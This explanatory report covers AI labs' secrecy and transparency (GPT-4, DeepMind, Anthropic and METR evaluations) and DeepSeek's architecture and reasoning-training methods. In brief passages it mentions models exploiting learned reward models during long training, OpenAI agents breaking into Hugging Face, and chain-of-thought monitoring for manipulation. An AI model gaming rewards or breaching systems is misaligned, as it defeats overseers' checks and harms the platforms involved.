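L = (a · C₄^b) · u^b + c

A reader can estimate b, c and the bracketed term from the chart but cannot separate a from C₄, and so cannot tell from it how much compute GPT-4 took. Rivals learned that a forecast could work across four orders of magnitude of compute, but not how OpenAI had made its training runs regular enough to forecast, which OpenAI described as a large part of the project.

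### Competition and safety

OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not explain how either applied to any particular detail it withheld.

OpenAI had a competitive reason to withhold details. It had launched ChatGPT less than four months earlier, and each setting it published might have spared a rival some experiments.

The safety reason for withholding GPT-4's size is less obvious. Secrecy can reduce risk only by making it harder for others to build similar models, perhaps with weaker safeguards, since it does nothing to stop customers from misusing GPT-4 itself. This is a serious argument, and it persuaded Cottier, who had no product to sell. But slowing other developers also protects OpenAI's lead, so outsiders cannot tell from the missing details which reason mattered more.

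OpenAI acknowledged that openness had scientific value, and said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh that value against competition and safety. In 2024 it also began withholding part of a model's output, hiding the full chain of thought of its reasoning model o1 from users.

### DeepMind's embargo and its departing staff

According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

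DeepMind had held back its Gopher paper for longer than the embargo period, apparently out of concern about harm, but the embargo's reported purpose was commercial. The stricter review also made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products. Rivals may learn few useful methods from such papers, but customers and safety researchers have good reason to want them.

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where researchers work, has suggested that the new rules also led DeepMind to lose staff. DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, its ratio of such hires to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions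 for people who care about research.

The evidence for that link is weak. The five current and former employees who explained the departures to Nolan blamed cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. A former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory were suddenly building products, which might have driven them away even if they could have published freely. Anthropic was the most common destination, taking 25% of those who left in the past year. It also keeps its main training methods private, so researchers who cared most about publishing such methods had little reason to choose it.

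### What the transparency scores measure

The best-known attempt to measure openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards developers up to 100 points, one for each kind of information they disclose. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025. Much of this rise and fall comes from how the index works rather than from companies becoming more open and then less so.

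In 2023 the team scored companies on public information. In 2024 it asked them to submit reports, and many disclosed things they had never published. The average company gave new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. Some of it was easy to give, since several companies just clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data.

In 2025 the team added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, so a company could disclose as much as before and still lose points. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies they scored.

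The list of companies also changed, and the four that were new in 2025 all scored poorly (DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each). Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent fall from 58.

Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. This is better evidence than the averages because it compares the same item from the same company. Meta submitted a report in both years and its score still fell by 29 points, though the stricter indicators may explain part of the drop.

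The index also covers much that would not help anyone train a model, such as energy use, rules for customers and the handling of user data. In October 2023, seven months after withholding nearly everything about GPT-4's training, OpenAI still came second among the six companies that the index has scored every year. One narrower group of indicators is more relevant to spillovers because it covers basic facts about the model, including its size and architecture. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on it in 2025.

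*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, counts released code instead. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code, and only four came with code under an open-source licence. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. This count does not measure published methods either, since a paper can explain a method in detail without any code, and GPT-3 was also released without its training code.

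According to the same chapter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their most expensive models. As a result, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, and the published figures don't show whether models have stopped growing. Training compute is easier to track because Epoch AI can often estimate it from the hardware and how long it ran.

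### Weights without the data

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish open weights, but on average they scored only about 30 on the transparency index. Anyone who downloads a model can see its size and design, because the software needs both to run it. But the weights do not show what text the developer used for training, how it cleaned that text, or which experiments failed.

Open developers tend to disclose more. The five with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, overall and in each of the index's three main areas. But IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, raised the group's average a great deal. Followers can also learn a lot from a developer with a low score. DeepSeek, for example, has published detailed papers on the design of its models, a topic that matters far more to other developers than most of the others in the index.

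Training data is one of the things companies disclose least, whether or not they release weights. Competition is one likely reason, since good data is expensive to collect and easy to imitate once a rival knows the sources. Copyright is probably another, because a developer that listed the books it trained on would make copyright claims easier to bring. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

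In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, but kept the training data private. A company can therefore release the weights of a weaker model while withholding the methods behind its best one.

### Safety research stays more open

The GPT-4 report came with a long "system card", a document that describes a model's risks and what the developer did about them. The card covered disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, among other risks. OpenAI also released its software for testing models.

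Anthropic now publishes long risk reports every few months. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews the 186-page report from August 2026. Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be useful, but he concluded that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. His favourable view assumes that the company did not leave out the worst information.

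Leading developers also still publish interpretability research, which studies how a trained model works internally. In 2025, for example, Anthropic described how one of its Claude models picks a rhyming word before writing the line that leads up to it.

Safety research can still help competitors. RLHF, for example, came partly from researchers concerned with safety, and companies later used it to turn language models into commercial assistants. A company that publishes its safety work freely may therefore give away more than it intends, and to be sure of avoiding this, it would have to withhold some safety work too.

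### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic has tried to reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by letting a few outsiders see unpublished information. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information might help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. OpenAI gave much the same reasons in 2023.

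METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

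That phrase could express either a safety concern or a commercial one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI development to slow down, and it would be odd to publish methods that speed up AI research while calling for a slowdown. Anthropic also had a lead to protect, and the redaction serves both purposes, as it did with GPT-4.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Even listing this evidence was sometimes difficult, because describing it clearly would have revealed it.

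The loss is greater because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. If the evidence had been clear, a summary would have been nearly as useful, but other experts who might interpret this material differently cannot examine it.

Inside access is still much better than none. METR had a private version of the August report and a large amount of other internal data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had a much weaker basis for these judgments.

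### What outsiders lose

Secrecy also makes published test scores harder to interpret, because a model that saw the questions during training may score well from memory instead of ability. In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much, and it estimated the effect on the scores. The GPT-4 report was still fairly open about such overlap. It disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data and that OpenAI had deliberately included some mathematics problems from another test's training set. By 2025, according to Wan and colleagues, no company was adequately disclosing how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

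Researchers outside the companies also find it harder to repeat experiments and check safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is a particular problem for the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it. Outside scientists have different incentives from company employees, since they would gain much less from moving fast but would still suffer in a catastrophe. Published evidence would also let them judge whether an evaluator had done its job or been too friendly to the company. Cotra works with METR, an evaluator, so this scrutiny would apply to her own organisation.

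Cotra does not expect companies or evaluators to publish everything. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it published a description of its methods but withheld its prompts and code. She accepts that evaluators have limited time and will have to let companies redact intellectual property.

Cotra also says that public documents are the main way competitors learn about each other's work, because rivals find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information in private. Attempts to set up such exchanges have struggled. Researchers at AI companies have told her that they read rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports for ideas about alignment training and monitoring, but usually find too little detail to help much. Other companies can adopt a safety method only if they know enough to try it on their own models,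 and the details they need may include the same facts about training that a leading developer wants to hide.

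## What did DeepSeek add to attention and model design?

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the designs of its best models in detail while OpenAI and Google were withholding theirs. It redesigned attention, the part of a Transformer that lets a model use earlier text, and the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. Both redesigns started from methods that Google researchers had published.

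### Why a model stores every earlier token

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the average of the values, using those weights:

output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

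Here q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of a key. If three tokens get scores of 2, 0 and 0 before the exponential, the first has a weight of about 79% and the others about 11% each. A layer contains many heads that do this at once with different queries, keys and values.

A token's key and value stay the same as the text grows, because each token draws only on the text before it. The model therefore stores them in a key-value (KV) cache in memory instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with every token, and each conversation needs its own.

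The cache takes up memory and also slows the model down. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can load the keys and values once and use them for many queries. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the whole cache again for each one. Shazeer (2019) noted in *Fast Transformer Decoding* that a chip's capacity for arithmetic can be a hundred times its capacity for fetching data, so the chip spends much of this time waiting for data.

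### How Google shrank the cache

Shazeer, at Google, proposed multi-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but all heads share one set of keys and values. In a small translation model with eight heads, this cut the time for each decoding step from 47 to 3.9 milliseconds and lowered the translation score from 26.7 to 26.5. A version with only one head had an equally small cache of keys and values but scored 25.8.

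However, sharing a single set sometimes made training unstable. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), also at Google, proposed grouped-query attention, a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set. They tested it on a large version of Google's T5 model. Full attention took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average, multi-query attention took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6, and grouped-query attention with eight groups took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1. Developers could also convert an existing model to grouped-query attention using about 5% of its original pretraining compute. Ainslie and colleagues acknowledged that Markus Rabe had developed the same idea independently.

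Meta and Alibaba used grouped-query attention in their large Llama and Qwen models, so by 2024 it was the usual choice for open developers.

### Latent attention, step by step

In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model. It stores a compressed vector from which the model can rebuild different keys and values for every head, instead of making heads share them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the details for the next model, which has 128 heads and keys and values of 128 numbers each.

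1. The layer multiplies the token's current representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, by a matrix that reduces it to 512 numbers. It stores this compressed vector.
2. It computes a separate key of 64 numbers that records the token's position. All heads share this key, and the layer stores it too.
3. When a later token needs the earlier one, two more matrices turn the 512 numbers into 128 keys and 128 values.
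4. Each head joins its own rebuilt key to the shared position key, compares the result with its query, and averages the values as usual.

In symbols, for a token with representation h and for head i:

c = W_D h, kᵢ = [W_K,i c ; RoPE(W_R h)], vᵢ = W_V,i c

The semicolon means the two parts are joined end to end. RoPE, a standard method, marks a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that depends on that position. Training adjusts all the matrices together with the rest of the model, so the compression comes to keep what the heads use.

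Without compression, each layer would store 128 keys and 128 values per token, each made up of 128 numbers, for a total of 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers. Latent attention stores 512 + 64 = 576, which is 57 times fewer. The table shows the Google designs applied to a model of the same shape.

| Design | Stored for each token | Numbers per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full multi-head attention | 128 keys, 128 values | 32,768 |
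| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 8 keys, 8 values | 2,048 |
| Latent attention | 1 compressed vector, 1 position key | 576 |
| Multi-query | 1 key, 1 value | 256 |

DeepSeek shrank the cache almost to the size of multi-query attention's, which is still the smallest, while giving every head its own keys and values. According to the V3 report, its method performs on a par with full attention. Grouped-query attention, which rivals were using, needs a cache 3.6 times as large.

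The model can avoid rebuilding thousands of keys for each new token. A head's score is q · (W_K c), which equals (W_Kᵀ q) · c, so the layer can apply W_Kᵀ once to the new query and compare the result directly with the stored vectors. *LIMINAL* (2025) explains that the matrix for the values can be merged with the layer's output step in the same way. The position key is separate because of this shortcut. If RoPE rotated the rebuilt keys, the score for each stored vector would include a different rotation, and no single merged matrix would work for all of them.

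*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the cache sizes of whole models. DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B stores 328 and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B stores 516. Llama stores about seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3 partly because it has 126 layers and DeepSeek-V3 has 61. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's cache takes about 9 gigabytes. With full attention it would take about 512 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of six of the chips DeepSeek trained on.

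Latent attention has a drawback for companies that split one model across several chips. Every chip needs the whole compressed vector, whereas with grouped-query attention each chip can hold just the keys and values for its own groups. *GQLA* (2026) calculates that, with the model split eight ways, latent attention takes 1,152 bytes per token per layer on each chip, compared with 640 for an equivalent grouped-query version. Whether another developer should adopt latent attention therefore depends partly on the developer's hardware.

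### Smaller experts and shared experts

In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model have far more parameters without using more compute per token. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and Google researchers later built it into Transformers. Their GShard design sends each token to two experts.

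Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, saw two weaknesses in such designs. With only 8 or 16 experts, each has to handle many unrelated subjects. Several experts also end up learning the same common knowledge, which wastes parameters. DeepSeek made two changes:

- It split each expert into several smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them, which leaves the compute unchanged. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations. Splitting each into four and choosing 8 out of 64 allows 4.4 billion.
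- It set aside a few shared experts that process every token, so that the others do not all have to learn the basics. Dai and colleagues credit the prototype to Rajbhandari and colleagues (2022), who had arrived at it for engineering reasons.

A DeepSeekMoE model with 2 billion parameters matched a GShard model that had 1.5 times the expert parameters and compute. A 16-billion-parameter version matched DeepSeek's own dense 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same text, with about 40% of the compute. The second result is more impressive, but only the first isolates what DeepSeek added, because most of the saving over the dense model could come from using experts at all.

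DeepSeek-V3 took the idea much further. Each of its expert layers has 256 ordinary experts and one shared expert, and a token uses eight of the 256. Each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues put its training compute at 250 billion operations per token, against 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Llama-3.1 405B. In DeepSeek's own tests, the V3 base model beat Llama on most benchmarks, including a mathematics test where it scored 61.6 to Llama's 49.0. Differences in data and training could account for some of its lead.

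Experts also create network traffic, because they sit on different chips and every token has to travel to the right ones and back. Zhao and colleagues calculate that on DeepSeek's network this traffic would limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user, even if nothing else added time.

### Keeping the experts busy

Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts. The rest learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Google's designs add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse.

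DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a simpler correction. The router scores each expert for the current token, adds an adjustment specific to that expert, and chooses the eight experts with the highest totals. After every training step, the program lowers the adjustment of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises that of each underused one by the same amount. Suppose two experts score 0.62 and 0.60 for a token and only one place remains. If the first has been overloaded for 30 steps, its total is down to 0.59, so the token goes to the second. The adjustment affects only which experts are chosen, and a chosen expert's influence on the output still depends on its original score.

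DeepSeek trained a 229-billion-parameter model with the penalty and again with the new method. Dropping the penalty raised the model's score on school mathematics from 70.7 to 74.5 and on a coding test from 40.2 to 46.3, though its MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.2. The usual penalty requires each text to use the experts evenly. In a further experiment on small models, DeepSeek required even use only across a whole batch of texts, and the penalty then did as well as the new method. The gain therefore seems to come from letting a single text use the experts unevenly, so that some can specialise in code, for example. Other developers who read about this experiment could get the benefit with either the new method or a batch-wide penalty.

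### What $5.6 million paid for

The V3 report gives a total training time of 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of these hours, or about 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. Extending the model to longer texts took 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

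Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting six operations per token for each parameter in use. That is about ten times GPT-3's total. The price was low partly because of the mixture-of-experts design and partly because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format. DeepSeek was the first to show that this format works in such a large model. Its engineers also had chips exchange data while computing.

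DeepSeek said that the sum covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on designs, methods and data. The sum assumes rented chips, so it does not show what DeepSeek paid for its own. It also excludes salaries. Post-training also used examples generated by an internal version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which had its own development costs.

The missing research is probably the largest compute cost. If DeepSeek's final run took a quarter of its research compute, a larger share than at MiniMax or Z.ai, the total would be $22 million. If the share was about a tenth, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be $58 million. These figures are only illustrative because DeepSeek has not published its budget. A rival that adopts DeepSeek's published design can skip much of that research.

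### Reading only part of the cache

Latent attention makes each stored entry smaller, but the model still reads every entry for each new token, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention reduces this work by reading only some of the entries.

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, designed a version with three branches, whose outputs the layer combines using learned weights:

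- One branch reads summaries. The layer condenses overlapping blocks of 32 tokens into one entry each, with a new block starting every 16 tokens.
- Another uses the scores of those summaries to find the 16 most relevant blocks of 64 tokens, and reads these in full.
- The last reads the most recent 512 tokens.

For a text of 65,536 tokens, the layer reads about 5,632 entries: 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones. From this the team expected attention, though not the rest of the model, to run up to 11.6 times as fast when the model is writing. In training measurements at the same length, attention ran 9 times as fast in the forward pass, when the model makes predictions, and 6 times as fast in the backward pass, when it works out corrections.

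Sparse attention did not make the model worse. The team trained a 27-billion-parameter model with each kind of attention, and the sparse version averaged 0.456 on nine general tests, against 0.443 for the ordinary one. It also did better on long documents. The ordinary model used grouped-query attention, so the experiment did not show how well sparse attention would combine with DeepSeek's latent design.

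*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a simpler method that does combine them, DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small extra component, the indexer, scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The qⱼ and kₛ are the indexer's short queries and keys, and the weights wⱼ depend on the current token. The layer runs full attention on only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is one in 64 at 131,072 tokens. The real saving is smaller because the indexer still has to score every token, although this takes little compute.

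DeepSeek added this to an already trained model. It first trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps, to imitate the model's existing attention. It then trained the whole model with the selection switched on, using 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the amount used to pretrain V3. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor on standard tests and scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents.

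Seven months before DeepSeek released the first version of this design, Yuan and colleagues advised against two of its main features. They warned that picking individual tokens instead of blocks is slow because chips have to fetch scattered data. They also trained a separate scorer to imitate attention, on a 3-billion-parameter model, and found that it did worse than their own method. Much had changed by V3.2, including the latent cache, which lets all heads share whatever the chip fetches. A rival that treated these published failures as final would have ruled out the design DeepSeek later built.

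### Compressing along the text

V3.2 reads only part of its cache but still stores all of it, since any earlier token might become relevant later. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shrinks the cache by merging neighbouring tokens, and alternates two kinds of layer. One kind merges every few tokens into a single entry and uses an indexer to choose which entries to read. The other merges far more tokens into each entry, which leaves few enough entries to read them all. Both keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.

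*Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) gives the compression ratios as 4 to 1 and 128 to 1. For 32 texts of 64,000 tokens each, the lightly compressed layers took 14.1 gigabytes, while almost as many heavily compressed layers took 0.34 gigabytes.

DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's compute to produce each token and 10% of its cache, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters per token. It estimates that the smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's compute and 7% of its cache. Some of the cache saving comes from storing most of the cache as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which nearly halves its size without changing what the model keeps in it.

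*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) goes further by letting several layers share one cache and storing most of it as 4-bit numbers. The table shows the cache per token, excluding the small fixed amount that the V4 models keep for recent text.

| Model | Bytes per token |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first model | about 389,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 |

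A million tokens of text now take less than one gigabyte of memory, while V3's design would have needed 70. V4.1-Flash also uses less computation to process prompts. The upper half of its layers take their long-range keys and values from the middle of the network, so most of the prompt can skip those layers. As a result, the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text. DeepSeek says this approach was inspired by YOCO, a 2024 design by Sun and colleagues.

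### Who uses DeepSeek's designs

DeepSeek releases weights and working code as well as papers, so other developers can copy a design exactly and check that it behaves as described. This avoids much of the trouble developers had reproducing RLHF.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, built its 2025 model Kimi K2 around latent attention and a mixture-of-experts design close to DeepSeek-V3's, with more experts and fewer attention heads. The French company Mistral used a very similar design for Mistral Large 3. Both companies had the means to design their own, but chose to start from one that DeepSeek had already tested at full scale. Adapting a tested design in this way is incremental research by the definitions in Cottier's study.

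The spread of sparse attention is harder to trace. Moonshot published its own block-based method, MoBA, in the same month as Native Sparse Attention, so MoBA cannot have been a response to it. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), which cites DeepSeek's V3.2 work, proposes a hierarchical indexer that works across layers. A month later, V4.1-Flash also had a hierarchical indexer, and its layers shared their selections. The two came out too close together to tell whether either team learned from the other.

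DeepSeek also uses methods that others developed. For V4 it adopted Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues had introduced and Moonshot had adapted for large models, and it followed several of Moonshot's settings. It also adopted hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information between layers. DeepSeek found that the original version often became unstable in deep networks, and added a mathematical constraint to fix this. V4's attention layers also use an attention sink, which lets an attention head give almost no weight to any token. DeepSeek cites OpenAI as one of its two sources for this method.

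Much less is known about whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use latent attention, because they do not disclose how attention works in their leading models. Any frontier developer could have adopted it since 2024, and Epoch AI cites it as an example of good research taste at companies with little compute. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use grouped-query attention rather than latent attention, but they may not resemble OpenAI's closed models, which run on different hardware budgets and serve far more people.

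Prices and speeds do not settle the question either. A closed model that handles long texts quickly or at a low price might use latent attention, an equivalent that its developer invented earlier and kept secret, better chips, or a smaller network. Because frontier developers keep their designs secret, outsiders cannot see what they have adopted from followers, just as followers cannot see what they have invented.

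## Did DeepSeek-R1 copy OpenAI's o1?

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, and R1 scored about as well as o1 on hard mathematics. OpenAI had published o1's results but little of its method. DeepSeek probably developed most of R1's method from its own earlier research and other public work, while o1's results gave it a good reason to spend heavily on that method. Text written by older OpenAI models also got into DeepSeek's training data, and outsiders cannot measure how much it helped.

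### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and let customers use an early version, o1-preview. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question test for strong high-school students. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved about 10% of the problems, o1-preview 45% and o1 74%. When o1 answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 83%.

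The announcement also described the general approach, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. OpenAI said that o1 had learned to correct mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. One chart showed the AIME score rising steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and another showed it rising with the compute used to think about each question.

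OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored answers. It published several of o1-preview's chains of thought as examples, but ordinary users saw only a summary written by a model. OpenAI said it decided to hide the full chains of thought after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so it did not want to train the chain of thought to follow its policies, or to show users the unfiltered result.

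In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that customers had to pay for the hidden tokens. He took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other developers from training on those tokens. He also expected other labs, including those that release open weights, to start replicating the results.

Besides knowing that o1 worked, these followers knew to try reinforcement learning on chains of thought. They also knew that more reinforcement learning kept helping and roughly what a successful chain looked like.

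### The public work around o1

Much of the groundwork was already public. In 2022 researchers showed that language models solve more problems when told to think step by step. Researchers then used a method called STaR to train a model on its own chains of thought, keeping only those that had led to correct answers. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI also trained reward models to judge each step of a solution as well as the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, cites all of this work.

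DeepSeek had also published its own research on reinforcement learning for mathematics seven months before o1. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

| Date | Developer | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeekMath, including GRPO |
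| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview, and test results for o1 |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite preview, a chat model without a paper |
| November 2024 | Ai2 | Tülu 3, with its data and code |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | The full o1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 and R1-Zero, with weights and a paper |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek | A peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, in *Nature* |

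*Tulu 3* gave reinforcement learning with mechanical checks its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ai2 used the method as the last stage of training, after training on worked examples and on preferences.

### How GRPO judges an answer

PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, needs a value model, which predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Predicting the reward is also harder with long chains of thought, because the model being trained may later reverse what it has written.

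GRPO does without the value model. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a procedure gives each one a reward, r. The training program then compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures how widely they vary. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

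The full objective is the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · D

ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip limits how much the program can gain from one batch of answers. If ε is 0.2, for example, making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain. The last term, β · D, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, as in InstructGPT.

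DeepSeek used unusually loose limits, which let the model move a long way from where it started. It set ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage because a low value discarded the updates for too many tokens, although a high one could make training unstable. It set β to 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's value, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

DeepSeek sampled a group of 16 answers to each question. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, gives this as the reason DeepSeek needed a base model that was already a decent guesser. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will get at least one right answer in 81% of such groups, compared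 with only 15% for a model that solves it 1% of the time.

GRPO takes less compute than PPO but is not clearly better. When DeepSeek compared them on MATH problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting but almost as well after careful tuning. OpenAI could have built o1 with PPO, so the choice of algorithm is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI.

### R1-Zero starts without worked examples

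DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model, directly from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. The company skipped the usual stage of training on good answers because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. Such solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that help solve a problem.

The rewards followed simple rules. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran code against tests. The model also got a reward for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because a model in long training tends to find flaws in them and score well without solving the problem. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), DeepSeekMath had used a learned reward model, so this was a change from the earlier method.

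R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% using the most common of 16 answers. Some of the gain came after DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from about 33,000 tokens to 66,000 at step 8,200. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. In one answer, an intermediate version produced the phrase "aha moment" and started re-checking its work.

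### Four stages to make R1 usable

R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English and Chinese, and was poor at ordinary requests. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. It trained the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought. These came from R1-Zero's correct answers, which DeepSeek-V3 rewrote and people checked.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
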